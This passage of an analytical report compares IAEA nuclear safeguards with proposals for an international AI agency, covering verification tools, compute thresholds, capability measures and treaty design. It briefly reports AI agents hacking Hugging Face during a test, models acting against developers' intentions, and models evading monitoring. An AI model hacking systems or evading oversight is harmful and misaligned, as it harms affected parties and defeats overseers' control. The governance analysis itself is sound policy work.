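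The agency used INFCIRC/66 to cover all of Mexico's nuclear activities in 1968, so comprehensive inspections did not have to wait for this research. The research mattered more in bargaining, because the Karlsruhe centre's proposal to limit inspections to strategic points within a plant offered West German industry a form of inspection it could tolerate. Without that limit, inspectors might have had wider access within each plant but reached fewer countries.

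Trained staff help to explain how fast the agency worked after 1968. It had a draft agreement ready within days of the NPT's entry into force, and its inspectors had already tried their methods at a reprocessing plant. But experience did not always bring the agency new work. When experts met in 1958 to discuss how to detect nuclear tests, the agency seemed the obvious body to police a ban because it was the only worldwide atomic organisation. Western governments, especially the United States, insisted that it stick to peaceful activities. By 1996 it had been inspecting for more than thirty years, yet the negotiators of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty chose to create a separate organisation.

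The powers in the Statute cannot explain the timing either, because they were the same in 1971 as in 1957. They helped because nobody had to amend the Statute to add to them. An amendment requires ratification by two-thirds of the members, and a 1999 amendment to enlarge the Board had still not come into force twenty-five years later. A review published by the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) quotes Roehrlich's view that the founders had "neither envisioned, nor explicitly excluded" a worldwide role in non-proliferation, though Thailand's clause on voluntary inspections suggests that at least someone had considered it.

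### Help as a reason to join

Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna, gives more credit to the agency's promotional work. Her book *Inspectors for Peace* (2022) argues that technical help drew in a large and varied membership, which gave safeguards a wider reach and made them "more than the interest of a superpower 'cartel'". Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024) discuss the argument at length in *Roundtable Review 15-24*, where one reviewer, Akira Kurosaki, asks how seriously the agency's leaders worried about its survival. The answer bears on whether the mixture of help and inspection was a strategy or a lucky accident.

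Roehrlich's argument probably explains how the agency got through its first years. Fischer likewise thought that providing technical assistance and promoting radioisotopes partly relieved its troubles. Spending on aid grew from $2.3 million in 1961 to $24.4 million in 1981, continuing to rise after inspections had become important.

The argument is less convincing about when inspections grew. The agency had broad membership from the start but inspected almost nothing at first. West Germany and Japan, whose consent mattered most after 1968, had advanced industries and little need for its help. Roehrlich herself dates the agency's central role in non-proliferation to the NPT. Her case is strongest for developing countries, many of which would have had little reason, without that help, to stay in an organisation that inspected them but exempted the nuclear powers.

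### A stronger agency, or none

Fischer, who took part in negotiating the Statute, thought a much stronger one was impossible. If it had required all members to accept comprehensive safeguards, the three nuclear powers would have refused, as would France and China, which wanted their own bombs. He thought some nuclear powers would have rejected even a rule requiring safeguards on exports, because their weapons programmes needed foreign uranium. Britain's programme depended on it entirely, and the American and French programmes depended on it heavily in their early years.

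The 1940s offer some support for this view. Western governments insisted on international ownership of dangerous plants and rejected the Soviet scheme of 1947 for inspecting nationally owned ones. There were then no international inspections for the next decade. Roehrlich concludes in the essay *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the nuclear order grew out of the instruments states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones available.

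If the Statute had failed in the same way in 1956, little would have been lost at first. The agency inspected nothing until 1962, and the United States would have kept supplying reactors under its own agreements. The larger loss would have come in 1963, when Washington wanted to transfer its inspections and Moscow was ready to cooperate, because there would have been no agency to take them over.

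Fischer's argument does not rule out smaller improvements, however. The United States could have moved its supply agreements to the agency much earlier. The United States and Canada could also have made future agency inspections a condition of supplying CIRUS. Both steps were possible under the existing Statute, but suppliers had to be willing to annoy their customers and perhaps lose some of them.

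Other cases suggest that the superpowers could have built an inspectorate fairly quickly if no agency had existed when they negotiated the NPT. Euratom had inspectors at work by 1960, about two years after it was founded. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and its inspectors started work in June 1997. At a similar pace, a new nuclear inspectorate might have started work between 1970 and 1973, or perhaps a few years later, because it would have had less experience to draw on than the chemical inspectors did. It might still have been ready before West Germany and Japan were, since their agreements did not take effect until 1977.

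The greater risk was a treaty without inspections. A senior American official proposed dropping the safeguards article in December 1967, even though an agency already existed to carry it out. Without an agency, the negotiators would also have had to decide who would control the inspectors, and a quarrel over seats on the Board had held up the Statute talks for about four weeks in 1956. They might well have left inspections out, as the American, British and Soviet governments had done in the test ban treaty of 1963. The agency's early founding therefore probably helped more by giving the Soviet and American governments an organisation to name in the treaty than by providing years of practice.

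### Starting deep or starting broad

Political scientists disagree about whether an organisation should begin with a few committed members or with many reluctant ones. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) favour a small start. Suppose nine countries each want a different strictness of inspection, from 1 for the weakest to 9 for the strictest, and decide by majority vote. If all nine start the organisation, they will settle on 5, the middle preference. If only the three that want the strictest inspections start it, they will settle on 8. Later applicants must accept 8 or stay out. As long as the founders can block any relaxation, the rules remain strict while the membership grows.

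Gilligan (2004) illustrates the idea with the Treaty of Rome, whose six members could integrate further because they had left out less willing countries. The strategy depends on outsiders eventually wanting membership more than they dislike the rules.

The case for starting with many members and few demands is that membership can change what governments want. They learn more about the problem, their officials come to trust one another, and they may be more willing to accept a stricter rule if they helped to write it. The ozone agreements are a common example. In 1985 the Vienna Convention committed governments to little more than cooperation and research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

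Comparing Euratom with the IAEA comes close to testing the two approaches, because governments set up both agencies in the same period for overlapping purposes. Euratom began with six members and inspection powers that a court could enforce. Denmark, Ireland and Britain accepted its rules when they joined in 1973, much as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect. But Euratom remained a European body and never tried to stop France from making bombs. The IAEA began with many members and few obligations, and now inspects in most of the world.

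Most of the new duties on IAEA members came from a separate treaty, not from members gradually persuading one another to accept stricter rules within the agency. The agency's history is therefore weaker support for starting with a broad membership than it seems. The two governments that pushed hardest for strict inspections exempted themselves, whereas Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assume that the keenest countries bind themselves first. Their argument that broader membership means shallower commitments also depends on all members accepting the same obligations, which Gilligan questions. In the IAEA, India sat on the Board for decades with inspectors in only a few of its plants, while Mexico had inspectors in all of its plants.

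Some of the agency's powers also shrank as its coverage grew. The Statute had promised inspectors access "at all times", but under INFCIRC/153 the agency eventually had to specify how many days they would normally spend at each plant in a year. Governments could also refuse an inspector, and Fischer recounts that some used this right to turn away whole groups, such as citizens of countries outside the NPT or people who did not speak fluent Spanish. This partly supports the warning about broad membership, because the agency gave up some access to bring in the large industrial countries.

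Fischer put part of the blame on the Statute's lack of detail. He thought it harder to win back lost rights than to write them clearly into a new agency's founding treaty. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, who had studied the IAEA's troubles, set out their inspection procedures at great length. They also let any member demand an inspection on another member's territory, unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

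## Who wants an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and how far does the comparison hold?

Many of those who have proposed an IAEA for AI run AI companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the IAEA's creation was a precedent for regulating the technology. He also asked for an American agency to license the most capable AI models. Later that month, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, he and two colleagues proposed an international authority that could inspect the largest AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies released their systems. They also wanted strong public oversight, but admitted they did not yet know how to design it.

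Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed a more drastic plan. A single secure international laboratory would do all research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and governments would ban such research everywhere else. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that somebody would then have to check for secret research. Hogarth's plan resembles the Atomic Development Authority of 1946 more than the IAEA, because an international body would do the dangerous work itself.

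### The proposals of 2026

In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested a body to govern AI, led by the United States with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he thought it could resemble the IAEA and might start by linking the American government's AI testing centre with similar institutes abroad. White House officials had previously indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI. Lehane described the IAEA as an organisation that sets safety standards, but those standards are mostly advice, whereas a safeguards agreement binds the government that signs it. A body that copied only the IAEA's standard-setting role would be much easier to create, but it could not check whether anyone followed the standards.

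OpenAI's plan of 8 June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), went further. It called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects. One goal was to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The NPT gives the IAEA no comparable power, since inspectors cannot order a country to stop enriching uranium it has declared. Altman and Pachocki wanted an outside body because commercial and national competition are hard to escape. Their plan also commits OpenAI to automating its own research, and they expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of it by March 2028. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that Anthropic, a rival, had made a similar statement a week before the plan.

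In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, Altman proposed a forum that would set standards, assess risks and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he named the IAEA as a model, along with aviation safety rules and financial standards. This version is the closest to Eisenhower's bargain of help in return for controls. An AI forum would have the IAEA's early problem if companies kept selling directly to customers outside it. But governments could prevent such sales. In June, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company briefly had to withdraw them.

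By September OpenAI was asking for mandatory American rules and for other countries to adopt compatible ones. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wanted the rules to cover when development should slow or stop. Governments could do this through similar national laws, without an international agency.

Diplomats and politicians have mostly described what they want AI governance to achieve without specifying an institution. On 16 September Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for UN Secretary-General, said that governments should regulate AI like nuclear weapons. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reports that she thought an agreement between the United States and China was essential. The next day, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former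 head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, argued that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI.

In November the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a framework for managing AI risks within a year (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He told the Security Council that this meant common methods to evaluate and verify risks, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks might require an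 international inspectorate, but national institutes or private auditors could also carry them out.

### Which of the IAEA's tools would work on AI?

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a country's nuclear programme. They fall into three groups: information from governments, information that inspectors collect, and other material such as news reports. For each tool, Krawec looks for one counterpart in the development of AI models and another in compute, the chips and processing work used to train and run them. Krawec then considers how complex each tool would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and whether it could be ready within a year. The paper takes no side on whether to set up an agency.

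Krawec works through three of the tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information about nuclear programmes | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reports that go beyond a country's legal duties | Companies publish more about incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium, because companies already publish some of this but would have to agree to more |
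| Complete list of the nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low, because a central body would need the power to demand it |

The ratings measure how easily somebody could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal. A public database would be useful for following trends, but it would miss most of what companies keep to themselves. In December 2026 Anthropic published results for three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A database of public sources could have held little about them before then.

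The hardware list, which Krawec rates lowest, is the nearest equivalent to the inventories central to nuclear safeguards. Compiling it is technically simple, since a data centre's owner presumably knows what equipment is in the building, but the authority to ask for it is missing. Many of the IAEA's other tools measure nuclear material directly and are harder to adapt to AI.

Krawec's most useful suggestion is to copy the way the IAEA checks its sources against each other. A company that hid a data centre might have to falsify its hardware list and explain its electricity use and chip purchases. Krawec recommends starting with an international research programme on verification, perhaps within the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that already runs an AI partnership.

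### Chips and fissile material

Some proposals that Wasil describes would have inspectors monitor advanced chips as the IAEA monitors uranium. The comparison has some merit, because few companies can make the best chips, and developers need large numbers of them in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. But an inspector who finds plutonium learns something definite, whereas one who finds a warehouse full of chips would still need to know what they had been used for, since they might be training a medical model or a model designed for cyberattacks.

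They could set a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days on 100,000 chips or about nine and a half months on 10,000. An inspector who knew how many chips a company had and how long they had run could calculate the largest model it might have trained. The IAEA can similarly estimate a reactor's plutonium production from its operating history.

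Such a limit would soon go out of date, though. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, in many cases far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. By contrast, the IAEA has counted 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb since the 1970s. A compute limit could still catch the largest projects, but the agency would have to keep lowering it as training methods improved, and each reduction would bring more companies under inspection.

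### Can anyone measure capability?

It would be better to limit a model's capability, which is what matters. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to keep building AI while people stay in control. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair only if each company judges its own safeguards, rather than having somebody else judge them.

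Their suggested measure was perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had put forward a week earlier. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. If the model gives the correct word *i* a probability of *pᵢ*, its average error over *N* words, called the loss, is:

**loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)**

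Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, so its average uncertainty is that of a choice among seven or eight equally likely words. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a group that tests AI models, who thought perplexity a better guide than compute because much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

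Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems or writing code that works. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

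Kaplan also warns that developers could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage would push companies to do more of the second, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. He would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

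Kaplan's examples are strong evidence against using loss alone. His additions would help, but an inspector would have to choose the tests, keep them secret and run them on the finished model, and companies and governments could dispute every choice.

Nuclear inspectors also depend on conventions, such as the "effective kilogram" in INFCIRC/66. Roehrlich rejects the claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. She argues that most nuclear crises have been disputes over where that line was, and that governments had to negotiate it. India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion is one example. But inspectors and governments could agree on how much a piece of plutonium weighed, and AI has no equally solid basis for agreement.

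### Private companies, copying and secrecy

Roehrlich also notes that governments controlled most of the dangerous nuclear technology in the 1950s, whereas companies lead AI development. This is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because the IAEA makes its agreements with governments, which then require companies to admit inspectors. The first reprocessing plant it inspected was private, and much of the bargaining over INFCIRC/153 was about protecting trade secrets.

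Private industry makes it harder to hire inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency could pay more or borrow staff from companies, but borrowed staff might be reluctant to report a future employer.

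A more serious difference is that AI models can be copied. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the material accounting that nuclear inspectors rely on would show nothing missing. A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs from the Netherlands also left no material missing, but Pakistan still needed years to build the centrifuges and enrich the uranium. Somebody who steals a finished model needs only enough chips to run it. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download. An agency might therefore control who trains the next generation of models, but it would have little hope of recalling a model that had already spread.

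Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he cites the secrecy of advanced work, the huge number of users, and the speed with which AI spreads into other systems. He calls verifying a comprehensive ban "practically impossible". He is probably right about a ban on all AI, because inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers everywhere. A limit on the most advanced models would be easier to check because it would apply to far fewer companies and data centres.

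Secrecy would still be a problem at those sites, because a developer's weights and training methods are among its most valuable secrets and governments may want to hide military work. Krawec mentions tamper-proof chips and cryptographic signatures as ways to confirm what a data centre has done, and suggests keeping hardware lists confidential, as the IAEA does with governments' reports. Companies can also choose to give up some secrets. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's figures showed competitors more clearly where it stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

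### Do governments agree on the danger?

Hiroshima and Nagasaki left no doubt about what an atomic bomb could do. Wasil thinks the founding of the IAEA depended on this kind of agreement about the threat. At the first global AI safety summit, in November 2023, governments recognised that AI might cause "serious, even catastrophic harm", but experts still disagree about whether and when it will. In September 2026 Guterres warned about the risk from AI soon after President Trump played it down, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*.

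Roehrlich warns against making too much of the contrast. She thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because several of the people involved believed they could not stop it. The failure of the 1946 plans for control supports her view.

A shared view of the danger is therefore probably necessary but not enough. Washington and Moscow backed inspections largely to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and the United States and China might find a similar interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from everyone else. But they would find it harder to exempt themselves from inspection, because they develop most of the advanced models.

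### The chemical weapons inspectorate as a model

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University, would rather model an AI agency on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, than on the IAEA. Their proposal came from a workshop in April 2026, where they examined a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties among many countries used an organisation's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. These organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight or nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

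From this they conclude that a worldwide AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. The treaty would also forbid members to obstruct one another's satellites and other national means of surveillance, a rule that in their data appears only in treaties between two countries. The figures are a good guide to what governments have been willing to sign but much weaker evidence of what works, because the database records what the treaties provided for, not how many violations the inspectors caught.

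The OPCW has two clear advantages as a model. It regularly inspects private industry, and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the weapons to every member, which avoids the unequal treatment that India complained of in 1956. But the Convention's central rule is a ban, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that nerve agents such as sarin have no ordinary civilian use. An AI agency would have to permit most uses of a technology while preventing a few, which is closer to the IAEA's task. The same researchers also point out that the Convention's procedures have lasted since 1997 because chemical weapons have hardly changed, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

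Neither organisation has solved enforcement. The OPCW can launch a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of giving notice, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments have not asked for one when a great power protected the suspect. They therefore propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. A country could still refuse to let the inspectors in, as North Korea did in 1993.

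Wasil's cases show what tends to happen after a state is accused of a violation. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council, but the OPCW did not open an official investigation. In Iran's case the great powers did act together. Security Council sanctions led to a deal under which Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew in 2018.

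Wasil does not dismiss inspections, which let governments check what their rivals tell them. An AI agreement might also need to last only until researchers had learned how to build advanced systems safely. In 2024 Wasil suggested that an international laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years for this. Even 10 years now looks optimistic, since OpenAI expects AI systems to do a significant part of its research by early 2028.

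## Should an international AI agency start weak and gain inspection powers later?

Some researchers think an AI agency should start with few powers and plan to grow as the IAEA did. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the fullest version of this plan. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with a double mandate borrowed from the IAEA's Statute, to spread the benefits of advanced AI and to keep its development safe and secure. It would take shape in five phases:

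1. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, evaluate each new generation.
2. The institutes share data and methods through an international network.
3. Governments agree on common safety rules at the international AI summits.
4. Monitors check whether companies follow the rules, at first by comparing what they publish with what they promised, and later by trying out remote monitoring of chips.
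5. Auditors make trial inspections of data centres.

Belfield's precedent for leaving inspections until last is the IAEA's first safeguards, which covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The case for a weak start has three premises:

- Rival governments will join an agency only if it asks little of them.
- Working together in the agency will build trained staff and trust.
- Governments can add inspection powers when politics allow.

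### Getting rivals to join

The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan and then joined an agency that had no right to inspect it, which supports the idea that rivals prefer an agency with modest powers. But for the next six years, Soviet delegates used their seat on the Board to oppose inspections, so a rival that joins because an agency is weak can also help to keep it weak.

Some governments may refuse even a modest agency, since making it weaker does little to win over a government that objects to having one. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that at the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

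Belfield proposes a companion treaty under which only countries that followed the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This would give countries a stronger reason to join than the IAEA could offer at first. Belfield points out that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, while each item of dual-use equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A chip treaty would close the direct route by which members bypassed the IAEA. But it would put little pressure on the United States, which controls much of the supply, and less pressure on China as Chinese companies made better chips.

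### Building staff and trust

Governments did not learn to trust inspections just by belonging to the IAEA, as the Board's early quarrels show. The agency's inspectors gained experience only when they had plants to visit, and the Soviet Union changed its mind about inspections mainly for reasons that had little to do with the agency.

Governments can also train AI testers without founding an agency. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that the British and American institutes worked together to test OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Joint testing like this probably builds more skill than years of meetings would, but cooperation between two close allies is little evidence that rivals would do the same.

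### Adding powers later

The IAEA started out weak in practice, but its Statute was strong on paper and gave governments the legal room to add to the agency's powers, which they did when politics allowed.

The Global Partnership on AI, which governments launched in 2020, had no such powers in reserve. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, recount that the first Trump administration demanded a clause barring the partnership from developing "high-level AI norms or policy". For at least three years, its steering committee took this to mean that its experts could not study AI governance at all, which astonished outsiders who had thought governance was its main purpose. Bryson was one of the experts and found the experience frustrating, so the account is not neutral, but the clause is clear. A body with such a clause cannot grow into a regulator unless its members rewrite its terms, and any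 member that liked the restriction would have reason to resist the change.

### Fourteen years in AI time

The most common objection to starting with a weak agency is that AI changes too fast to wait for the agency to gain inspection powers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by two-thirds each year.

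Both measures can be set against the pace of past inspectorates:

| Period | Length | AI cycles | Fall in computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute in force to INFCIRC/153 | Nearly 14 years | 7 to 27 | About 3.5 million times |
| NPT opens for signature to INFCIRC/153 | 2 years 9 months | 1 to 6 | About 20 times |
| Eisenhower's speech to the Statute in force | 3 years 8 months | 2 to 7 | About 55 times |
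| Chemical Weapons Convention opens for signature to first inspectors at work | 4 years 5 months | 2 to 9 | About 125 times |

Suppose governments agreed today to monitor every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but took 14 years to let inspectors in, as the IAEA's members did. If the trend held, developers could by then match such a model with about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Belfield estimates that GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, took about 70 times as many. The trend is unlikely to hold for that long, but even the quickest case in the table would leave a fixed limit badly out of date.

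Others reply that AI institutions can move faster. *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, argues that AI regulation need not repeat the decades of back and forth over nuclear power. The UN's scientific panel on AI is some evidence for this, since it published its first report 22 months after UN members committed to creating it in September 2024.

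Rules can also change without a new treaty. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to review computing limits every year or even every couple of months, and the EU's AI law already lets officials revise its threshold. The IAEA's Board likewise replaced its safeguards rules, INFCIRC/26, with INFCIRC/66 after about a year of drafting.

These replies show that experts can write and update rules quickly once governments want them. But most of the IAEA's 14 years passed before governments agreed to open their whole nuclear programmes, and a panel that only writes reports does not need such consent. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI governance has to work at "software speed" and that treaties may be too slow. Delegating the technical details to a standing body would help, provided the treaty already gave inspectors the right to enter.

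### What can go wrong in the meantime

Early limits on access tend to last. The Board's 1961 rules exempted small stocks of natural uranium and let governments refuse an inspector, and both provisions outlived those rules. If the first AI agreement left out military projects or models that companies use only internally, those who benefited would defend the exemption in later negotiations.

Scher and colleagues add an argument with no close nuclear parallel. As long as nobody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors need to watch only training, which takes thousands of chips in a few places. Once such a model exists, they also have to control who runs it, which would require much more intrusive checks. An agency that put off inspecting training as too ambitious would therefore have to ask for even greater powers later.

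Promotion can also spread a technology before inspections are in place. The United States signed nuclear supply agreements with dozens of countries before the IAEA made its first inspection. Belfield's proposed agency would both share the benefits of AI and check its safety, and it could repeat this mistake if the sharing came first. Making access to chips depend on safeguards should reduce the risk of repeating what happened with the CIRUS reactor, which India received with no inspections attached. Private companies are already spreading AI so widely that an agency's own aid might add little.

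Critics also fear that governments would use a weak agency as an excuse to do nothing more. There is little support for this in the nuclear record, because the IAEA's existence did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from negotiating the NPT and probably made the negotiations easier. The Global Partnership on AI is a better example of what critics fear. In 2023 the G7 countries gave it the leading role in their new process on AI governance, although its own terms kept it away from policy.

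### Broad powers, used on request

An AI treaty could copy the IAEA Statute by giving inspectors wide powers and letting governments decide when to invite them. Countries could join easily, and they would not have to negotiate a second treaty later. The IAEA's experience suggests that the powers might go unused for years, because countries with something to hide would not ask for inspectors and suppliers would not want to annoy their customers.

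Villalobos and Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest a framework convention, a treaty that starts with general duties and adds detailed agreements later. At the outset, they would list the later agreements, set a timetable for negotiating them, and specify how to verify compliance. The IAEA's Statute had no timetable, so this would be an improvement. But a deadline needs a penalty for missing it, as North Korea's long delay under the NPT showed.

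### Inspections that start automatically

Deciding in advance what triggers inspections is another way to avoid waiting for political agreement. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with a computing threshold. Above it, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could halt development if the risk was unacceptable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise argues for binding rules and a threshold that triggers a pause.

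The IAEA has used a trigger of this kind since 1965, when INFCIRC/66 gave inspectors access at any time to any reactor that could make enough plutonium. The rule worked because engineers could calculate a reactor's output beforehand. Nobody can yet reliably predict an AI model's abilities. Proposed computing thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of ten thousand. Britain's AI institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

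An incident could also trigger an inspection. Aguirre reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. Under an incident rule, inspectors could have gone to OpenAI without any government having to accuse the United States. But they would have arrived after the damage, and companies might hide incidents to avoid inspection.

Scholefield and colleagues also mention that, for security reasons, an institute may be able to test the most sensitive models only if companies in its own country developed them, so other countries would have to accept its results. The Soviet Union objected to this as "self-inspection" when Euratom proposed it, and China or the United States would probably object just as strongly.

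### A small group first

OpenAI prefers to begin with a coalition, and in September 2026 it called for an American-led one on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Two days later, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted global AI standards to cover self-improving AI. Euratom shows that a few willing countries can set up serious inspections quickly and add members later.

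But most of the willing countries are not the ones that matter most. That same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Neither Finland nor Norway is home to a leading AI developer. A Western group that included the United States could inspect its own companies thoroughly, but it could not slow them down for long without letting Chinese companies catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

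The United States and China are therefore probably the smallest group that could make a lasting difference. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal for the two countries to begin talks immediately and set up an initial agency under UN auspices by 2028.

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a second case of a weak start that led to strong inspections, and it took fifteen years. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the two rivals' first agreements to limit nuclear arms, signed in 1972, relied on satellites and other surveillance from outside, because the Soviet Union thought inspectors would be spies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked every truck that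 left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

### A ban from the start

People who want to prohibit superintelligence think any gradual plan is too dangerous. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed banning AI training above an agreed amount of computing, then holding talks on an enforcement agency. By September 2026, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti was urging governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot".

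The idea now has support in legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Burnham to back the British bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, wants governments to act at home without waiting for a treaty. Aguirre, its president, calls on every country to license AI developers and to halt recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Brakel (2026) asks for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement in *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's response to a joint statement by heads of state.

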